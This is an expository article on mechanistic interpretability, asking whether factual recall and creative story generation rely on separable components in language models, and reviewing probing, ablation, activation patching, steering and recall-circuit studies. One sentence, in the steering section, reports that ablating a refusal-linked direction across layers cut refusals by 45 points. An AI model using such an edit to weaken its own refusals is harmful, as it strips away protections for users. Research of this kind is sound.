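# Factual Recall and Creative Generation Inside Language Models: Locating, Separating and Controlling the Components

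## What is being looked for, and what would show that it has been found?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time, by computing how probable each possible next piece is and then picking one. The same network can name the capital of Australia and write a sonnet about a lighthouse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such abilities by finding the parts of the network that produce them. Since the early 2020s they have looked for the parts involved in factual recall, and more recently a smaller group has looked for those involved in writing stories or coming up with unusual ideas. If the two sets of parts turned out to differ, a developer could perhaps show users which set was active, or let them adjust the balance between the two.

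It is hard to establish whether factual recall and creative generation differ inside a language model. Some of the difficulty is experimental, but a surprising amount comes from deciding what would count as an answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so one running vector per token accumulates the work of all the layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model components, write the update at layer $l$ (leaving out a normalisation step) as

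$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Each step adds to the vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. A researcher can therefore examine what any one component added and what happens without it.

Attn stands for a set of attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions by computing how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adding a transformed copy of the relevant vectors to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, and its hidden units are called neurons. One set of weights determines which patterns in the residual stream activate a neuron, and another determines what the neuron adds to the stream when active. For this reason, researchers often describe MLP layers as a key–value memory, and much of the search for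 stored facts starts from this description.

Neurons make awkward units, though, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more properties than it has neurons if each property gets its own direction in the space of activations and the directions are nearly at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands,

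$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, each direction $f_j$ is a feature and $a_j$ is its activation. The features come without names. In the usual pipeline another language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a description rests entirely on when the feature activates, and carries no information about what the feature does to the output. A feature with the label "fiction" is one that tends to be active on fiction. It may or may not help the model write any.

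### One procedure for both

Given "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Canberra". Given the opening line of a sonnet, it spreads its probability over many continuations, and a sampling step picks one. The model uses the same weights and the same computation in both cases, and nothing in the architecture marks one output as retrieved and the other as invented.

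The tasks also overlap in content. A story set in wartime Lisbon is better if the writer knows roughly what Lisbon looks like and who was fighting whom. Removing a model's knowledge should therefore hurt its stories somewhat, even if the machinery for storytelling were otherwise quite separate, and a lesion that damages grammar will hurt every task. We should expect recall and generation to be at most partly separate, and the open question is how much.

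### What counts as recalling a fact

A model performs factual recall when it produces a fact that it learned in training and that the prompt does not contain. Several other processes produce outputs that look the same.

A model may answer a factual question by reading the answer in its prompt rather than recalling it. If the prompt includes a paragraph about Canberra, attention heads can copy the answer from it. This possibility matters when choosing control tasks. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) searches for components that help a model tell stories and uses OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, as its non-story control. OpenBookQA suits that purpose because it requires no characters or plot. But each question comes with the relevant scientific fact and mainly tests the use of that fact together with some common sense,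 so a lesion that does not change OpenBookQA scores is weak evidence that recall is intact.

The model may be reciting memorized text. Memorization, in the narrow sense, means storing training text closely enough to reproduce it word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for this by splitting a training passage in two, giving the model the beginning and checking whether it produces the exact end. It also reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes the same distinction, counting it as knowledge to know that Paris is the capital of France and as memorization to remember the exact sentence that said so. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides recited text into passages the model has met many times, passages it can rebuild because the pattern is predictable, and rarer passages that it reproduces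 anyway.

A model may also answer a factual question by guessing. Asked where Federico López was born, it can name a Spanish-speaking country based on the name alone. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) uses this example to explain why many fact queries do not test memory, and filters out queries that are easy to guess or have more than one correct completion. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) lists other shortcuts, such as shared wording between question and answer, or prompts that make some answers more likely whatever the subject. Researchers who use unfiltered questions to locate "recall" components may therefore find components used for guessing from surnames instead.

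Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. An invented detective in a story the user asked for is not a hallucination, because the story does not present him as real. Studies differ in what they count as hallucination. He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, count every wrong answer to a trivia question, so their hallucination rate is an error rate.

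### What counts as being creative

Creative generation is harder to measure than factual recall because it has no equivalent of a correct answer. Researchers use four kinds of measure, which are not interchangeable.

In tests of divergent thinking, test-takers give many different ideas in response to an open question. They list words as unrelated to one another as possible in the Divergent Association Task, and unusual uses for an everyday object in the Alternative Uses Test. Psychologists developed both to measure creative potential in people. Both are quick to score, but listing unrelated nouns doesn't involve plot, voice or revision. Scores on the two tests also don't reliably rise together. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that an intervention on activations raised scores on the Divergent Association Task but not on the Alternative Uses Test.

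Narrativity is how strongly a text has the properties of a story. Liu and colleagues score it as

$$\text{Narrativity} = \tfrac{1}{3}(\text{Agency} + \text{Event sequencing} + \text{World building}),$$

each on a scale from 1 to 5. Agency concerns characters who experience and respond to things, event sequencing concerns a clear order in time, and world building concerns a setting that a reader can imagine. This is a measure of form. A thoroughly clichéd tale can score 5, and so, presumably, can an accurate account of a shipwreck, while a fine lyric poem with no events in it will score low. Components that track narrativity might therefore have as much to do with writing history as with making things up.

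He and colleagues measure creativity by the diversity of a model's correct answers. They choose trivia questions with three or more acceptable answers, sample 50 responses to each, discard the wrong ones and count the clusters of meaning that remain. This score is objective, and it builds in the common requirement that a creative product be useful as well as new. But every answer counted is a stored fact, so by the definition given above the score measures how widely a model recalls. Any trade-off found between this score and accuracy is therefore a trade-off between two properties of recall.

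The remaining option is to ask people whether a story is original or good. Human ratings come closest to what most users mean by creativity, but they are slow and expensive to collect, raters disagree, and a rater cannot tell whether a striking plot is new or already appears in the model's training data. Many studies use a second language model as the judge instead. Liu and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human labels and found a rank correlation of at least 0.83, which is reassuring about narrativity. The labels did not cover originality, so this result does not show how well such a judge would rate it.

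### Three claims and the methods that support them

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain set of neurons is responsible for recall. The weakest claim is correlation, meaning that the neurons are more active when the model recalls a fact. A stronger claim is dependence, meaning that recall gets worse without them. Selective dependence is a still stronger claim, meaning that recall gets worse without them but story writing does not.

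How much evidence is needed depends on the purpose. An indicator that detects recall needs only a correlation that holds on new inputs. Showing that recall and story writing use separate components requires selective dependence in both directions. Ronge and colleagues count part of a model as representing a concept if the part activates together with the concept and manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the output. This criterion requires correlation and dependence but not selectivity, so a component that every task depended on could meet it.

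Probing supports the correlation claim. The researcher records activations $h$ on a thousand factual prompts and a thousand story prompts, for example, then trains a small classifier such as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ (a weighted sum squeezed to lie between 0 and 1) to tell them apart. High accuracy on fresh prompts shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that any later layer uses it. Some of that accuracy may also have nothing to do with what the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions "predictive" of social emotion because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. In the 2025 paper, a probe was trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at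 random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe still predicted sentiment better than chance, presumably because random layers pass along a lot of information about which words a sentence contains. SAEs also produce interpretable-looking features in untrained transformers. The obvious safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only what exceeds that baseline.

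Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a component by setting the component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measuring what gets worse. Using the average disrupts the network less, since zero may be a value that the other components never receive in ordinary use. A drop in performance may come from general disruption rather than from losing what the component does. Performance may also hold steady even though the model normally relies on the component, because other components compensate, which the interpretability literature calls the hydra effect.

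Activation patching is more precise. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" and replaces the activation at one component and token with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the country and the rest of the network uses it. Patching supports the claim that the answer depends on that activation for a specific contrast (France against Italy), and it disturbs the network less than deletion does because it inserts values the model produced. The results are still sensitive to the choice of prompt pair and metric, and patching part of an activation can change the answer through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use.

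Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Take a set $A$ of inputs with some property and a set $B$ without it, average the activations over each, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. If $A$ held stories and $B$ held encyclopedia entries, a positive $\alpha$ would ideally make the output more story-like. Steering with an SAE feature works the same way, with the feature's direction in place of $v$. Success shows that the direction can control the behaviour, which may be all that matters to someone who only wants to control the output. It does not establish any of the three claims above, because it does not show whether the model uses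 that direction without steering.

### Why successful steering does not reveal the mechanism

Researchers at Anthropic took a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" in Claude 3 Sonnet and fixed it at five times its maximum activation. The model had answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, but with the feature fixed it suggested walking across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues describe this case, and found in their own replication on Llama 3.1 that steering is fragile and its results depend on the layer, the strength and the context. An activation five times the feature's maximum never occurs in ordinary use, so the effect might run through circuitry that the feature does not normally engage.

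Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measure how much this matters. Their main case is a pair of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Other researchers had published these features as signals of whether the model knows an entity such as a film or a song. Che and Li compare answering with abstention, where the model says it does not know, so the comparison does not involve creative writing.

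The published evidence held up. The features did separate known entities from unknown ones, and strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Then Che and Li looked at the size of the push. On ordinary questions the feature's value had a median of about 5 and never exceeded 31.7. Steering drove it to about 118. When they instead set it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from none. Setting it to 118 at that same single token raised abstention by 12 points. (The 46-point jump came from steering every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, so 12 and 46 are not directly comparable. The contrast between 1.5 and 12 is the clean one.)

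They also exchanged values between matched questions. Let $\Delta$ be the natural difference in abstention between questions about unknown and known entities. Installation copies the feature's value from an unknown-entity question into its known-entity partner; removal copies in the opposite direction. Each effect is then a fraction of $\Delta$:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in abstention after installation}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\text{fall in abstention after removal}}{\Delta}$$

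A feature that was the whole mechanism would score about 1 on both. The "unknown" feature scored 0.12 and 0.07, neither clearly above zero. The test can detect a real mechanism, because a set of 147 features that governs whether a tiny model writes "is" or "are" after its subject scored about 0.95 on both.

Installing and removing a steering vector can give very different results when the vector is computed by the difference-of-means formula. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction's natural value reproduced 0.89 of the contrast, but removing it eliminated only 0.07. In Gemma the figures were 0.27 and 0.61. A researcher who tried only installation on Llama would have concluded that the direction was the mechanism, while one who tried only removal would have discarded it. Redundancy could explain the Llama result, if other components carry the same information and compensate for the loss.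 The effect also depends on how many layers and tokens are edited. In another test by Che and Li, zeroing a direction linked to refusing instructions at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

### Why random lesions are needed

Removing any four thousand neurons from a language model will probably make it worse at something. A drop in story quality after ablating "story neurons" therefore means little unless it is compared with the effect of ablating an equal number of neurons chosen at random. Liu and colleagues make this comparison using the average result from ten random sets for each targeted set.

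Targeted damage can impair a model far more than random damage of the same size. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one component of the attention mechanism in the first thirteen layers of Gemma-3-1B cut the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, while random damage of the same size left it at 27.3. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), intact and randomly lesioned models both scored between 93.97 and 94.82 on a clinical aphasia scale, just above the cut-off of 93.8. Lesions of the same size aimed at particular symptoms did more harm. In these cases, the number of parts removed cannot explain the damage.

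A random control set should, at a minimum, contain as many components as the set being tested, but where the damage falls also matters. Damage concentrated in one critical layer may be worse than the same amount spread across many, so *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) lesions parameters proportionally from all layers and components. With SAE features, nearly all are inactive on any given text, so a random draw removes almost nothing and is a very easy baseline to beat. Che and Li match their random sets for how often the features fire as well as for their number. Those sets moved the model's preference between "is" and "are" by at most 0.65 units, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. It would be good to see this more demanding comparison used more widely.

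### Double dissociation, and its limits

To test for selective dependence, interpretability researchers have borrowed a standard from the study of brain damage. If one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another shows the reverse, neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and have traditionally inferred two separate mental modules. In a language model, researchers create the lesions themselves.

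In this invented example, set A came from a search for recall neurons, set B came from a search for story neurons, and a panel rates the stories from 0 to 10.

| Invented data | Fact questions correct | Mean story rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 8.0 |
| Set A ablated | 32% | 4.8 |
| Set B ablated | 72% | 5.6 |

Removing set A lowers the model's factual accuracy by 60% and its story rating by 40%. Removing set B lowers the accuracy by 10% and the rating by 30%. These results fall short of a double dissociation, even though facts seem to depend on A and stories on B, because removing A lowers the story rating more than removing B does.

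In both columns of the table, ablating A did more harm than ablating B. This could happen even if neither set has a special function. A might simply be the heavier lesion, perhaps because its neurons are more active. Stories run to hundreds of tokens and can go wrong at any of them, so they might deteriorate under light damage, while one-word answers hold up for longer and then collapse. Light damage would then produce the row for B and heavy damage the row for A. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005), a review of lesion experiments on small neural networks, discusses this pattern as a resource artefact, in which two tasks draw on one resource in different ways and which task does better depends on how much of the resource survives. Researchers can test for this by ablating random sets of neurons of increasing size and plotting the two scores against each other. If the curve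 passes through the points for both rows of the table, the amount of damage is enough to explain the results without specialised neurons.

A full crossover could not be explained by one ablation doing more damage overall. Suppose ablating A left the fact score at 32% and the story score at 7.8, while ablating B left them at 78% and 4.8. A would have to be the more damaging ablation to explain the fact scores and the less damaging one to explain the story scores.

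Even a full crossover is weaker evidence for separate systems than was traditionally assumed. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, but nobody concludes that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. Similarly, two tasks can share nearly all their machinery, with each relying on one small part that the other doesn't use. They can also share all of it and differ only in which of them has a back-up route when a part fails. The hydra effect makes this a concrete possibility for language models.

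Neural networks have produced examples. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, lesioned a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly hurt abstract words and damage to another mainly hurt concrete ones, although the network had no separable components. Bullinaria replies that the two sites did contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and that the remaining dispute is over what to call a module. That seems right, and the unequal contribution matters more here than the name. His more damaging point is that in small networks a single unit can matter so much that dissociations appear in arbitrary directions, and that these vanish as the network grows. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reaches a related conclusion from a network with one mechanism, where apparent double dissociations were just the tails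 of a bell curve. Language models are far larger, but a study that ablates three attention heads and reports the most striking of many comparisons runs a similar risk.

In Bullinaria's simulations, items that appeared often in training or followed a regular pattern survived general damage longest. If the same holds for language models, a test made up of famous facts will make recall look spared after a lesion that has weakened it across the board, so a comparison between fact recall and story writing needs fact questions of varying difficulty.

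Architecture probably affects how cleanly the components can be separated. In the aphasia study with the clinical scale, lesions aimed at two different syndromes were hard to distinguish in a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. They were easier to distinguish in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports selective impairment in both directions in Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models: disabling recall circuits lowered factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling reasoning circuits caused a comparable drop in multi-step inference. This is the right pattern, but the effect is modest, since most of the factual precision survived the loss of the supposed recall circuits. The reasoning task was also solving puzzles, which is very different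 from writing a story.

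## How does a language model recall a fact?

Most research on factual recall uses very short prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by), and the model supplies the attribute (Apple). Researchers have used thousands of such prompts to work out a fairly detailed account of recall. Early MLP layers gather information about the subject, attention brings the relation to the end of the prompt, and later attention heads pick out the answer. These experiments involve no creative writing, so they can't show whether a model uses the same components when it writes a story.

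### From Beats Music to Apple

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed this account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by studying two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already answered correctly.

Both models read from left to right, so the vector for each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. At "Music", the last token of the subject, the model has no access yet to the words "is owned by". It therefore has to gather a lot of information about the company at this position, without using the relation to narrow it down.

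The researchers used the logit lens to see what the vector at this position contained. This technique applies the model's output step to a vector before it reaches the final layer, which turns it into a ranking of the vocabulary. For the subject "Iron Man", the top-ranked tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". To measure this across subjects, they calculated the attributes rate, which is the share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, it was 4.1% for the average of the subject's input vectors, before any layer had processed them.

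MLP layers did most of this enrichment. Setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

The answer has to come out at the last token of the prompt, "by", and only attention can move information there. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. A transformer computes a score for each pair of positions and converts the scores to weights, so adding

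$$M_{N,c} = -\infty$$

to the score between the last position $N$ and an earlier position $c$ makes that weight zero. Blocking the subject tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%. The layers at which this damage occurred differed. The relation reached the last token first and the subject information followed in the middle and upper layers, even in prompts that put the relation before the subject.

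Attention often carries the answer itself from the subject to the last token. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last token whose top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer. At least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject cut the attention layers' extraction rate to 30.2%. The heads were selecting the answer, not simply copying the top-ranked word from the subject's vector, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since giving the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's vector cut the rate by up to half.

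Attention heads seem to store some facts themselves, as well as transporting facts stored in the MLP layers. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head were enough to link the subject's tokens to the answer, ranking it in the top ten. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads.

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so part of the rise in the attributes rate could come from vectors becoming easier to read, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole trend. The 88% drop is in words related to the subject, not in correct answers. In almost a third of prompts, no attention layer's output ranked the answer first, so this account describes the usual way these two models recall a fact, not the only way.

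### MLP layers as key–value memories

The idea that MLP layers look things up is older. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the output of an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) has the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b.$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the incoming vector $x$ matches the key, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The layer then sums the values, each weighted by its key's match, and adds a constant $b$. If the vector for "Music" matched a key for Beats Music, that key's value could add "Apple" to the stream.

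To find out what the keys match, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked 160 neurons at random. For each one, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 training fragments that activated it most. The students found at least one pattern for each neuron's key and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as having television shows as the subject.

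The values were harder to interpret. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared the top-ranked word with the word that had followed the key's strongest fragment. The two words almost never matched in layers 1–10. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

"Memory" here covers more than facts. A neuron that responds to fragments ending in "substitutes" does not store a fact about the world, and some of the values promoted words like "each" and "part". Such neurons presumably help predict any text, including stories. The experiment is good evidence that MLP layers work by matching patterns, but weak evidence that they store facts.

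Each layer combined many entries instead of retrieving a single one. A typical input activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. Some researchers still argue that particular "knowledge neurons" hold particular facts, but that claim needs separate evidence. Researchers also still use the key–value description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, restates the formula and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

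### Causal tracing

To find where a model handles a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, disrupted the model's information about the subject and then restored part of it. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject tokens, with a spread three times that of the model's input vectors in general, and the model usually fails to predict "Seattle". In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace the vector at one token and one layer with its clean version, then let the model compute everything after that as usual. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that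 vector carried enough information about the Space Needle for the rest of the model to produce the answer.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}[o]$ its probability when vector $h$ is restored. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which reuses the method, gives an example with a prompt about the Space Needle. Noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.400.

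Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half, and this peak at the subject was the new finding. Restoring vectors at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers, also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

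Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored vectors in low layers while holding the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, whereas holding the attention outputs corrupted instead had no comparable effect. So the clean information in the lowest layers helped only through the MLP layers above them.

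The peak for MLP layers marks a region rather than a single layer, because the method restores several neighbouring layers together (ten, in the Space Needle example above). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J and found a similar structure, but attention in the earliest layers also mattered at the last subject token, probably because the model was assembling the name from its tokens.

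Meng and colleagues proposed from these results that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. The 2023 pathway study gave a larger role to the lower MLP layers and to the attention heads' own weights. Part of this disagreement is over labels, since layer 15 of 48 is "middle" in one paper and could count as "early" in the other. The methods also differ, because restoring a vector shows that it is enough to bring the answer back, while deleting outputs shows which ones recall depends on. Neither method shows where the weights store the fact, and experiments that edit the weights have made that question much harder to answer.

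### Several weak contributions

In the account so far, the last token's query leads an attention head to retrieve the owner of Beats Music. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a more complicated process in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before a model assigns probabilities it gives every word a score, called a logit. The step from the final vector to the scores is nearly linear, so the score of a word $w$ is approximately

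$$\text{logit}(w) \approx \sum_{c} c \cdot u_w,$$

where $c$ runs over the vectors that the heads and MLP layers added at the last token, suitably rescaled, and $u_w$ is the output direction for $w$. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the word. For attention heads, the researchers also split the contribution according to which earlier tokens it came from.

For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads, called subject heads, read almost entirely from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and promote countries in general, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last token also promote countries in general. Italy is both a country and associated with the Colosseum, so these contributions add up to make it the model's top prediction.

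The paper illustrates the principle with a program that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. The program adds 1 if the number is even, adds 1 if the number is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold, so neither check is enough alone.

The model's runner-up answers are good evidence for this account. For the Colosseum, it ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania has nothing to do with the Colosseum and Rome isn't a country, but each is an answer that one kind of component would promote on its own. Subject heads also promoted the wrong kind of answer when the question changed. When the model was asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one head still promoted "basketball".

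Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that suppressed the answer. Cutting the direct contribution of any one group made predictions worse for all eight relations tested, but by very different amounts. Cutting the relation heads' contribution raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 710% on questions about countries and by 11% on questions about nutrients. A search for "the recall heads" based on country questions would therefore be misleading about recall in general.

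These shares also matter for whether recall and invention can be separated. Relation heads and MLP layers together supplied 54% of the score, but neither promoted the right country more than other countries. Presumably they would promote countries just as much for an invented castle, which is useful in a story but also helps produce a plausible wrong answer. If so, much of what produces a correct answer in this model isn't specific to recalling facts about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues did not test fictional subjects, so this remains an inference.

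The evidence is limited to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mostly with common categorical answers such as sports and countries. The boundary between mixed heads and the others is also somewhat arbitrary. The results conflict with the 2023 pathway study, in which the last token uses the relation to query the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them concerned with countries.

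Size may explain some of the difference. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. The head read only from the relation tokens, but information about the player had already moved to those tokens. When the researchers blocked that movement, the head promoted the same sports for every player. They expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than the ones they describe.

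The same account partly explains the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". On this account, recall starts from the tokens of A and looks up B, so training on "A is B" strengthens that lookup but leaves any lookup from B to A unchanged.

### When the prompt contradicts a fact

Writers of fiction often ask a model to go along with something untrue. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this, with no story. They told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They created 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with wrong capitals, and compared answers from memory (Warsaw) with answers from context (London).

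Models answered from memory more often when the country or the false capital was common in the training data, so they gave the false answer "Beijing" less often than "Palikir". Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory, and this preference appeared first for the most frequent countries.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer. They used a version of the attribution method described above to calculate how much each head raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". They selected a memory head, which consistently pushed towards the remembered answer, and an in-context head, which pushed towards the answer in the prompt. They tested each head by multiplying its value vectors (the information it passes along) by a number.

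In Pythia-1.4b, multiplying the memory head's vectors by −0.7 increased the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share taken from memory from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the memory head had a smaller effect, raising the share taken from memory only to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLP layers may hold enough of the knowledge that adjusting attention cannot raise it further.

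Scaling a single head out of 384 by −0.7 changes most of the answers. One reason to doubt that this head is a switch between memory and context is that a negative factor reverses the head's contribution rather than turning it off. Like the outsized pushes in Che and Li's steering experiments, this intervention therefore provides little evidence about how the model normally settles the conflict.

Second, the effect did not carry over to other facts. On a broader dataset, with claims such as one that Google developed the Apple A5 chip, the same intervention made both kinds of answer rarer and invalid answers more common. This may be because the words that the head's weights promote most strongly are largely geographical. Yu and colleagues conclude that the "memory head" handles knowledge of one domain rather than truth in general.

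### Heads and MLP layers together

Most of these studies examine one kind of component at a time. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, instead treated the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They went through the edges of GPT-2 Medium one at a time, set each to zero, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer $o$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$:

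$$S(e) = \log G(o \mid s, r) - \log G_{/e}(o \mid s, r),$$

where $G$ is the model and $G_{/e}$ is the model without edge $e$. They discarded an edge if the drop was below a threshold. The edges that survived, fewer than 10% of the total, made up the circuit for that type of knowledge.

When run without the rest of the model, the circuits had the right answer among their top ten words an average of 73% of the time on the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the whole model. On other facts of the same types, the circuits averaged 47% and the whole model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

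The averages hide wide variation between types of fact. On new facts about the languages of countries, the circuit scored 75%, compared with 16% for the whole model, perhaps because removing the other components removed interference. On the colours of the insides of fruits, the circuit scored 13%, compared with 93% for the whole model. Both scored zero on new capital cities, so that part of the test is uninformative. A random circuit is also a weak baseline, since a model stripped of most of its connections at random will hardly produce sensible text at all.

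The researchers traced the main steps by which the model recalls that the official language of France is French. One head in layer 14 reads the relation and promotes words like "language". Another head in the same layer reads from "France", and its output already contains "French". Both feed into MLP layer 17, after which "French" is the top-ranked word. Heads in layers 18 and 20 help raise its probability further. The MLP layer at the end of the prompt combines evidence from the subject and the relation, much as one would expect from the additive account.

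The timing differs from that of the 2023 pathway, in which attention extracts the answer fairly late. Yao and colleagues saw the right answer rise gradually through the early and middle layers of the GPT-2 models, but sharply within a few layers of TinyLLaMA, a small model of a newer design. How distinct the stages of recall are may therefore depend on the model.

They also examined a failure on the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called". Before layer 15, the model had built up support for both "Ringgit", the correct answer, and "Malaysian", but a head in that layer then selected "Malaysian". This is a single example, but it shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant fact.

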